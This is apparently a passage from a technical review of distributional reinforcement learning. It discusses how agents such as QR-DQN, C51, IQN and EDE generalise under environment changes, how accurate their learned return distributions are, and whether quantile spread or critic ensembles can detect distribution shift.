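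Tolerance of extreme targets can hurt an agent when the extremes are real outcomes. Suppose the alternative to the short road always returns 9. An agent with only four quantiles estimates all of them as 10, as in the earlier example, and takes the short road. An expected-value learner that has correctly learned the short road's mean of 7.8 takes the alternative. If crashes then become more frequent, the quantile agent's average return falls while the expected-value learner still gets 9, although both are risk-neutral. More quantiles would fix this example, but it shows that tolerating noise during training does not guarantee protection against changes afterwards.

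### When the lava moved

An early test of a distributional agent in a changed environment comes from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In a small grid, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a lava lake. A bridge crosses the lake in the same place throughout training, but in the test it is one cell higher or lower, at random. Each step takes away 1 point, reaching the goal adds 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would therefore score about 40.

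The researchers tested Rainbow, an extension of DQN that combines several improvements, including C51's return distribution. They compared it with A2C, an actor-critic agent whose critic estimates only the mean return. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the seeds.

| Agent | Critic | Mean return with the bridge moved |
|---|---|---|
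| Rainbow | Return distribution, 100 atoms | −72.5 |
| A2C | Mean return | −78.5 |

Both kinds of agent failed. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, which gives a return of −100. The gap of 6 points is weak evidence on whether learning the distribution helps, since Rainbow differs from A2C in many other ways, such as storing and reusing old experience.

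Learning the return distribution could not have helped here, even with CVaR, because every move in this world is deterministic. As long as the agent never steps into the lava, nothing in the learned distribution distinguishes a cell next to the lava from one far away.

Leike and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. One is a policy that responds to the lava's observed position. Rainbow received the whole map as input, but the lava never moved in training, so nothing required the network to use that information. The other is a risk-sensitive policy that stays as far from the lava as possible. Learning such a policy from returns would again need some randomness in training, such as occasional wrong moves.

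### Unseen levels in Procgen

Training on many different maps encourages an agent to look at where things are. Researchers can test whether this carries over to new levels with Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and tested them on the full range of levels. The new levels come from the same generator, so they differ in layout and appearance but follow the same rules.

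QR-DQN did better than DQN on these tests. Both agents chose actions by their estimated mean return and explored with the same schedule of random moves, so this comparison isolates the effect of the distributional critic much better than the lava test does. Jiang and colleagues showed the gap in a chart, without a table of scores.

One proposed explanation is that learning the distribution reduces value overfitting. Two levels can contain screens that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the background, but lead to different returns. An agent that predicts a single number for each screen can be accurate on both levels only by using those details to tell the levels apart, and they are useless on a new level. A distributional agent can instead predict that either return is possible.

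Unlike the earlier explanations, this one directly predicts better behaviour on unseen levels. But it is incomplete, because a distributional agent also has an incentive to use the background. Recognising the level would let it predict the right return with certainty and so lower its loss. In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues told an expected-value agent which level it was playing. This should have removed the conflict between levels, but even the training scores did not improve.

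The larger gains came from exploration. Jiang and colleagues' own agent, EDE, has five output heads on one shared network, and each head predicts 200 quantiles for every action. EDE separates two kinds of uncertainty:

- Epistemic: the variance between the heads' predictions for the same quantile, averaged over all quantiles.
- Aleatoric: the variance between different quantiles, after averaging the heads.

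If all five heads agree that the short road returns either 10 or −100, the aleatoric uncertainty is large and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Another trip would teach the agent nothing. In training, EDE picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + φ × σ(s, a),

where σ is the square root of the epistemic part and φ sets the strength of exploration. EDE collects experience with 64 parallel copies of the agent, each with a different strength. Versions that lack some of these parts show what each one contributes:

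| Agent | Learns a return distribution? | How it explores | Result on the full range of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | Random moves | Baseline |
| DQN with an ensemble bonus | No | Total uncertainty | Worse than DQN |
| QR-DQN | Yes | Random moves | Better than DQN |
| QR-DQN with an ensemble bonus | Yes | Epistemic uncertainty | Better than QR-DQN |
| EDE | Yes | Epistemic uncertainty, varied strength | Almost 3 times the median score of QR-DQN |

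Learning the distribution gave a modest gain by itself and also made the exploration bonus work. The same kind of bonus hurt DQN, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to DQN's mixing of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. QR-DQN also did significantly worse when it explored using its total uncertainty than when it used only the epistemic part. A designer who replaces DQN's critic with a distributional one and changes nothing else can expect only the modest gain.

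Exploration can improve generalisation even when the agent doesn't learn a distribution of returns. Jiang and colleagues trained Q-learning agents from the top left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and tested them from the bottom left. An agent that preferred rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from the new start. One that explored with random moves did much worse, even though both had learned the training route. The result was similar on a larger grid where, only during the test, wind blew the agent two cells off course with a probability of 40%. Because these agents stored mean values in a table, Lyle and colleagues' theorem implies that an equivalent distributional learner with the same experience would have acted identically. The whole benefit therefore came from the experience.

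*Explore-Go* (2024) qualifies this account for neural networks. In discussing work by Jiang and colleagues, it attributes part of the benefit of exploration to implicit representation learning, meaning that more varied experience also helps the network learn better features.

### Better training or less sensitivity?

Jiang and colleagues also published scores on the training levels and on the full range of levels, so readers can calculate the drop between them. The table compares EDE with PPO, an expected-value agent, on three games.

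| Game | EDE, training levels | EDE, full range | PPO, training levels | PPO, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 8.4 |

On Bigfish, EDE scored about six times as high as PPO on the full range of levels, but the two agents had almost the same drop, 5.4 and 5.5. EDE did better there because it had learned the game better. On Miner, EDE had a tiny drop because it had hardly learned the game. It performed much worse than policy-optimisation methods on three other games as well, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the long-term planning these games require.

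Training scores also correlated strongly with test scores on many of the games across seven earlier algorithms, all related to PPO. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in Procgen is learning the training levels, not transferring to new ones. So even if learning the distribution only improves training, it can still raise absolute scores on new levels.

Results on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode and has no separate set of test levels, also suggest that improvements should not be credited to learning the distribution alone. After a million steps, Rainbow scored 4.3%, slightly less than PPO's 4.6%, while a version of Rainbow with EDE's exploration scored 11.7%. Both Rainbow agents learned a distribution. The version with EDE's exploration also used quantiles instead of C51's atoms and a larger batch for each update, so exploration may not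 account for the entire difference.

### Noise in what the agent sees

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, studied agents trained on noisy observations of their state. In experiments on classic control tasks, continuous control tasks and Atari games, distributional agents were less vulnerable than expected-value agents to random noise and to noise chosen by an adversary.

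With tables, both kinds of learner still converge for a fixed policy under this noise, so Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the loss function. For a linear learner with weights w, features x and a target U, the slope of the squared loss with respect to the features has size

|U − w·x| × ‖w‖.

If noise makes the prediction error 100 times as large, this slope also becomes 100 times as large, and a few bad readings can upset the training. C51's loss with a linear layer before the softmax has the slope

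Σ (pᵢ − mᵢ) wᵢ,

where pᵢ and mᵢ are the predicted and target probabilities of atom i. The absolute differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2. The slope therefore cannot exceed twice the size of the largest weight vector, however strong the noise is.

This argument is about the cross-entropy loss and would apply equally to a classification loss built around a single mean. Many versions of DQN also limit the prediction error in each update to between −1 and 1, which caps the slope in a similar way, so the contrast is sharpest with a plain squared loss. The agents in this study also trained with noise throughout, so the results show that distributional agents learn better from unreliable sensors. The results are weak evidence about an agent that trains with clean observations and encounters noise only afterwards.

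A trained distributional agent can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, developed a measure of how strongly a small change in a game screen or a network parameter affects the agent's output. They applied it to a C51 agent trained on the Atari game Breakout. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to one fragile screen lowered the estimated mean return of the agent's preferred action from 6.52 to 0.52, and a different action then had the highest estimate. The same kind of change to a screen 59 steps later altered the estimates by less than 0.01.

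Sui and colleagues use the return distribution to find weak points, which a designer could then address with additional training data, but they do not present the distribution itself as a defence. The Breakout example does not compare C51 with DQN, so it does not show whether C51 is more or less fragile than an expected-value learner.

### Newer benchmarks

Rainbow's failure in the lava world is now mainly of historical interest, because newer benchmarks separate the kinds of change more carefully. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests DQN, A2C and PPO in a gridworld with separate changes to the transitions, observations, starting positions, rewards and how the policy selects actions. Running a distributional version of DQN in the same tests would show which of these changes, if any, learning the distribution helps with.

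*Tape* (2026) tests agents on rules they did not see in training. Its environments are cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to a fixed rule. DQN's success rate fell from 7.3% on familiar rules to 4.8% on new ones, and PPO's fell from 7.0% to 4.2%. A version of DQN that trains on randomly altered inputs did slightly better, with 8.2% on familiar rules and 5.6% on new ones. This comparison again has no C51 or QR-DQN agent, and with success rates this low, a gain from learning the distribution could be hard to distinguish from chance.

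*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares DQN and QR-DQN directly on four chaotic systems, but without changing the environment at test time. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state soon lead to very different outcomes, so returns look random to the agent even though the physics is deterministic. On two of the systems, the agents learned to suppress the chaos, and QR-DQN's advantage over DQN was small or inconsistent. On the other two, the chaos persisted, and QR-DQN learned better and more stable policies. This fits the earlier finding that quantile learning is most useful when returns vary a lot. However, PPO trained in about a fifth of the time that DQN and QR-DQN needed, and neither exceeded PPO's best return except on the Logistic Map.

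## Are the learned distributions accurate enough to act on?

A cautious agent needs the shape of its learned return distribution to be accurate because CVaR uses only the worst tail, whereas an agent that chooses by the mean can do well even if the shape is wrong. The link between CVaR and changed environments also assumes the true return distribution of the nominal environment, but a trained agent has only its own estimate. The few direct checks suggest that this estimate is good when the risks are large and easy to see, and unreliable when they are small.

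### Quantile learning can settle on the wrong distribution

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that quantile learning converges for a fixed policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The limit is generally not the true return distribution, however. Each update squeezes a mixture of many possible returns into m quantiles, and the errors build up from one state to the next. The average gap between the learned and true quantiles is at most

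(highest possible return − lowest possible return) / (2m(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99 and 200 quantiles, this limit is a quarter of the range of possible returns. With 50 quantiles it is the whole range, so the limit guarantees nothing. The actual error can be much smaller, especially if the environment has little randomness. If only the first step is random, the limit for 200 quantiles falls to 1/400 of the range. C51 gains less from a deterministic environment because its projection keeps spreading probability out, so Rowland and colleagues suggest quantiles for mostly deterministic environments.

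They illustrate the error with an agent that moves at random between two states. A step in the first state gives a reward of 2, a step in the second gives −1, and γ = 0.9. The agent would get the highest return, 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, only by staying in the first state forever, which has probability zero. Yet a learner with two quantiles puts half of the probability on exactly 20. Its upper quantile θ takes its target from the same quantile one step later, so it must satisfy θ = 2 + 0.9θ, which gives θ = 20. With 100 quantiles, the learned distribution is very close to the true one, but one quantile remains at 20.

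If the two rewards were −2 and 1 instead, the lowest quantile would by symmetry be −20, a return that never occurs. This error matters most to a very cautious agent. With 100 quantiles, CVaR at α = 0.02 averages the lowest two, so half of its weight would fall on that impossible return.

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* notes that the quantile estimates may converge to a set of points instead of a single one. For example, if a road returns 10 or −100 with equal probability, every number in between is a valid median.

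### Ignorance that looks like bad luck

These results are for tabular methods. A neural network must also estimate quantiles for states it has rarely or never visited, and errors in those estimates can be mistaken for real risk. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) showed that the variance of a single network's quantiles is a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty because it also includes epistemic uncertainty.

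Suppose two networks have had little experience of the long road, which always returns 5. Network A has quantiles of 2 and 8, and network B has 5 and 5. The quantiles of network A have a variance of 9, although the road has no randomness at all. Clements and colleagues use both networks to separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

- Aleatoric: the covariance between the two sets of quantiles. This is 0 here, because the quantiles of B do not vary.
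- Epistemic: half the average squared difference between matching quantiles. This is ½ × (9 + 9)/2 = 4.5.

The method correctly attributes all the spread to ignorance, but it can detect only errors that the networks do not share. If both networks had quantiles of 2 and 8, the aleatoric estimate would be 9 and the epistemic estimate would be 0.

Clements and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a cliff. The direct path has a mean return of 4.8, but the wind on the ledge has a 5% chance of blowing the agent off. The safe path always returns 4. Two cautious agents subtracted half of the estimated aleatoric standard deviation from the mean. One calculated it from the quantiles of a single network, and the other from the covariance. Both learned to take the safe path, but the single-network agent took longer and fell more often while learning, because it mixed epistemic uncertainty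 into its aleatoric estimate and so made the estimate too high.

### Checking the predictions by restarting the game

One can check a trained agent's predicted risks by restarting a simulator from the same state many times and recording the outcomes. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) did this for QR-DQN, C51 and IQN.

The audit concentrates on states where caution could change the decision. For the two actions with the highest means, μ₁ and μ₂, it calculates

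excess Wasserstein gap = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|,

where W₁ is the average gap between the quantiles of the two actions. On the two roads, the short road is better by 5 at 98% of quantile levels and worse by 105 at the other 2%. This gives W₁ = 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 105 = 7. The means differ by 2.8, so the excess gap is 4.2. Compare the long road with the third road from earlier, which returns 5 with probability 0.98 and 105 with probability 0.02. Here W₁ and the difference in means are both 2, and the excess gap is 0.

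The gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile level. Any sensible risk measure then ranks the two actions the same way. A positive gap means each action is better at some quantile levels, so a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently.

For each trained agent, the audit has four steps:

1. Run the agent, collect 2,000 different states and rank them by the excess gap in the learned distributions.
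2. Choose 49 of these states, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking. Two of the bands make up the top 2%.
3. For both actions in each state, restart the game 2,000 times from saved copies, take the action, and follow the agent's usual policy from there.
4. Compare the learned gap with the gap in the actual returns.

Prasad counts a predicted trade-off as refuted if the learned gap is above the 97.5th percentile of the plausible values for the actual gap. He counts it as confirmed if, after correcting for the large number of tests, the actual gap is larger than the differences that arise by chance between two samples of returns from the same action.

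Two earlier versions of the audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, each saved copy of the game included its random number generator, so all the restarts played out the same way and every predicted risk looked false. The second used only 200 restarts and counted any gap above 0.05 as real. But a gap estimated from samples is almost never zero, and in one Breakout state it reached about 0.22 by chance. The second version therefore counted two thirds of the predictions as confirmed when the gaps were all noise.

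### Most of the strongest predictions were wrong

Prasad trained 33 agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games in which the previous action sometimes repeats at random. For predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking, the table gives the share that the restarts refuted.

| Agent | Training runs per game | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 5 | 84% | 84% | 66% |
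| C51 | 3 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 3 | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After the correction, the audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. In the rest of the ranking, it refuted between 5% and 20% of the predictions, but this doesn't mean those predictions were more accurate, because a small predicted gap is hard to refute even if the actual gap is zero.

Some of the errors are obvious. In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet the network predicted that the two actions had different risks, with an excess gap as high as 0.44.

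More training did not lower QR-DQN's refutation rate on Breakout, which was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, even though its score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The errors also differed between training runs. When Prasad took a trade-off that one network strongly predicted and checked it in the other networks trained on the same game, the typical gap was only about 4% as large. The spread therefore seems to come from the learning process rather than the game.

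Prasad also compared the ranking with a random one by shuffling the learned gaps among the audited states. The refutation rate in the top 2% was 79% before shuffling and 81% after, and the learned and actual gaps were uncorrelated. These two results add limited evidence because the games contained hardly any real trade-offs, and no method can rank states correctly if the actual gap is close to zero everywhere. The audit is strong evidence that these networks predict risks that don't exist, but it provides little evidence about whether they would miss real ones.

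### Is the cautious choice the safer one?

In the top-ranked states where the two actions' actual CVaRs clearly differed, Prasad checked which action had the higher learned CVaR. The table shows how often QR-DQN picked the safer action at α = 0.1, and how often it would have done so by choosing the action with the higher learned mean.

| Game | States | Safer action by learned CVaR | Safer action by learned mean |
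|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |

Caution clearly helped in Breakout but did harm in Seaquest, where it picked the safer action less often than chance would, and only 24% of the time at α = 0.25. IQN showed a similar benefit in Breakout (79% against 42%), but C51 did better with the mean in all three games. Prasad found no way for a user to tell in advance whether caution will help or harm.

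The samples are small. The audit confirmed no trade-offs, so the action with the better CVaR was probably also better at most other quantile levels. If so, the table mostly shows whether the learned CVaR or the learned mean better identifies the best action overall. In Breakout, choosing by the learned mean gave the wrong action more than half the time.

### A corridor with known risks

An audit that confirms nothing might be unable to detect real risk. To rule this out, Prasad built a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. Both choices have the same mean reward, and the agent can observe every value of g.

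The same audit of QR-DQN now confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs. The other four states had g = 0, so there was nothing to confirm. The learned and actual gaps had a correlation of 0.92, and choosing by the learned CVaR gave the safer action in at least 99% of the states where the actual CVaRs clearly differed. With much smaller gambles, down to g = 0.05, the audit confirmed between 96% and 100% of the real trade-offs at each size.

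So QR-DQN can learn risks accurately when they are immediate and visible, but the corridor is much easier than most tasks. A robot's risk of falling may depend on many later steps and on a policy that changes during training. Prasad has no test with known answers for such faint risks.

### Caution, averaging and recalibration

Prasad tried three remedies on MinAtar. The first was to train QR-DQN to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 at every step, the kind of step-by-step caution used on robots. Acting on the tail did not make it more accurate, as the restarts refuted between 88% and 98% of the agent's strongest predictions and confirmed none.

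The second was to average the quantiles of five networks trained on the same stored experience. This lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, the only ones confirmed on MinAtar, but the correlation between the learned and actual gaps stayed near zero.

The third was recalibration, in which Prasad fitted a rule on some of the states to convert learned gaps into actual ones, then tested it on the others. This worked well in the corridor. On MinAtar, the best rule shrank the strongest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the predictions no longer included any real trade-offs. An agent with gaps this small passes the audit, but only because it hardly ever predicts a trade-off.

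This is one single-author preprint about small games with little real risk. Another audit, of QR-DQN agents trained by others on full-size Atari games, refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest. Those agents had trained without random action repeats, but Prasad audited them with repeats, so their networks could not have learned that randomness. He audited the agents he had trained himself only under their training conditions. The audit also ignores errors that affect both actions equally, such as a lower tail that is too optimistic everywhere.

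### A lower bound from the wrong distribution

In the duality argument, CVaR is a lower bound on the mean return when no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely. When the distribution is learned, this bound is calculated from outcomes the network predicts, which may not be possible in the environment.

Network A has quantiles of 2 and 8 for the long road, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 2, although the road returns 5 even under the worst reweighting. The bound is still true, but an agent that relied on it would prefer a road that always returns 3, and would lose 2 on every trip without gaining any protection. Overestimating the CVaR is more dangerous. If a network's learned distribution omits the crashes on the short road, its CVaR for that road at α = 0.1 is 10 when the true value is −12, so the bound is false even if the environment never changes.

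Prasad's results mainly concern the first error. They suggest that some of an agent's caution may be a response to noise in its own network, and such caution gives no reason to expect protection against a particular change. The results on robots do not depend on this, because the researchers counted actual collisions and falls. But if the robots' critics were as inaccurate as the ones on MinAtar, the duality argument would not explain why the cautious robots did better.

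The learned distribution has been useful in driving, where the risks can be much larger than in MinAtar. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained agents to drive a simulated truck across an intersection with a blocked view. In sparse traffic, a risk-neutral IQN agent drove through at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes, about as often as DQN (10.7%). With α = 0.5, IQN slowed down where it could not see and collided in 0.1% of episodes, but its average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. The restarts in Prasad's audit would probably confirm a trade-off of this size.

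### Can a wider spread reveal a changed environment?

If networks make wider predictions for unfamiliar states, these errors could be useful, because a sudden increase in the spread might warn an operator that the environment has changed. Stan (2025) tested this idea on CartPole in a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*. CartPole's physics is deterministic, so a perfect network would have almost no spread in the training environment.

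Stan trained QR-DQN with ten quantiles and a pole length of 0.5. He then ran the agent for 100 episodes at each of several pole lengths and measured the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles in the second half of each episode.

| Pole length | Average spread |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.03 |

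The spread detected every large change and did not react to the two small ones, which left the agent's performance intact. But it is a poor measure of how large a change is. It peaked at a pole length of 2 and then fell, so it was smaller for a pole 40 times as long as in training than for one twice as long. With the shortest pole, the spread tripled, although the agent still balanced the pole for the full 500 steps.

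The experiment is only a small illustration with one training seed. Stan counted any increase above 0.01 as a change, a threshold that would be far too low in an environment with real randomness. The agent also dropped the longer poles early, so the second half of those episodes consists largely of states in which the pole is about to fall. The spread may reflect these states more than the new length.

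A more basic limitation is that a critic's spread depends only on the state and action it receives as input. CartPole's state contains the positions and speeds of the cart and pole but not the pole's length, so in the same state the network predicts the same spread for every length. The spread can rise only after the change has led the agent into unusual states. If the crash probability on the short road rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the input at the junction stays the same, so the agent predicts the same distribution.

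### Several critics that can disagree

An ensemble separates unfamiliar situations from risky ones more directly. Several networks learn from the same environment, and their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how to do this with distributional agents, using the same split between quantiles and networks as the exploration method EDE.

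The ensemble quantile network (EQN) of Hoel and colleagues contains ten IQN critics. Each critic trains on a different random half of the experience and adds the output of a fixed, random network to its own. These fixed networks make the critics' predictions differ in situations that training has not covered. EQN calculates aleatoric variance as EDE does, but it calculates epistemic variance from only the critics' predicted mean returns.

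A backup policy stops the truck before the intersection if either variance exceeds its limit and the truck can still brake in time. The designer can adjust both limits after training. But the epistemic variance can miss disagreement about risk. Networks A and B both have a mean of 5 for the long road, so EQN would assign them no epistemic variance.

The table shows results in dense traffic of the same kind as in training, from 1,000 test episodes for each of five trained agents.

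| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ten mean-value networks | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| IQN, α = 1 | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| IQN, α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| IQN, α = 1, with an aleatoric limit of 2² | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, both limits | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Stopping when the aleatoric variance was too high prevented as many collisions as training with α = 0.1 and caused less delay. This is further evidence that the learned spread contained information about risk. But stopping works only where it is a safe fallback. A truck can stop before an intersection, while a walking robot may have no equivalent.

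Hoel and colleagues then tested the agents with faster traffic. The crossing cars drove at up to 15 metres per second in training, and the test raised this maximum in stages to 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so hidden cars did not affect the results. Without an epistemic limit, collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. With a strict limit, collisions stayed close to zero, but more episodes timed out because the truck did not cross.

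The ensemble of ordinary mean-value networks recognised the faster cars as well as EQN did, so disagreement between networks was enough, without learning a return distribution. The ensembles took longer to train, at 72 hours for the mean-value ensemble and 96 for EQN, compared with 12 for DQN and 24 for IQN. Their networks also disagreed only when there were enough of them and the random part was strong enough.

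Speed was part of what the truck observed, so the critics received input values that were absent from training. Worn brakes would not produce such unfamiliar values, at least at first, so the ensemble would fail to detect the change, just as a single critic would.

Members of an ensemble may agree even on unusual inputs. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, require an agent to be more uncertain in environments very different from its training environment. They point out that finite ensembles may fail this requirement for extreme states, as may dropout, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which applies such methods to electricity networks, combines several IQN critics with dropout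 and adds a term to the training loss that pushes their mean estimates apart. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) also relies on differences between critics to detect unfamiliar situations.

### Comparing the prediction with what happens next

A detector can avoid the blind spot by predicting the next state and then checking the prediction. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors using a trained DQN agent on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. It introduced nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics, a third of the way through the episode. Its ensembles predict next states, not returns, so the results apply only indirectly to distributional critics.

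The table shows three of the detectors. The first column is the probability that a step after the fault gets a higher alarm score than a step at the same time in a normal episode, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The second is the share of normal steps that trigger a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the faulty ones. The delay is the average number of steps until the first alarm, out of a possible 334.

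| Detector | Correct ranking | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Error of the ensemble's closest prediction | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent states | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |

Disagreement, like the spread of a critic, depends only on the current state and action. The second detector also uses the next state, and it ranked faults much better. Its long delay comes from a very high alarm threshold, which is set to the highest score in a set of normal episodes. The third detector tracks quantities such as averages and trends over recent steps, and needs no ensemble.

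For some faults, even the best detector did poorly. Its ranking score was 0.636 when the fault altered the effect of only the main engine, and 0.697 when observations were delayed. Small faults were also hard to detect. The prediction-error detector scored 0.927 for a strong change in the physics but only 0.608 for the weakest change that Mittag and colleagues tried.

Rare events are even harder, because most episodes look normal even after the change. On the short road with a crash probability of 0.06, 94% of trips go exactly as in training. There is a 29% chance that the first 20 trips include no crash, in which case a detector triggered only by crashes would not yet have detected the change.
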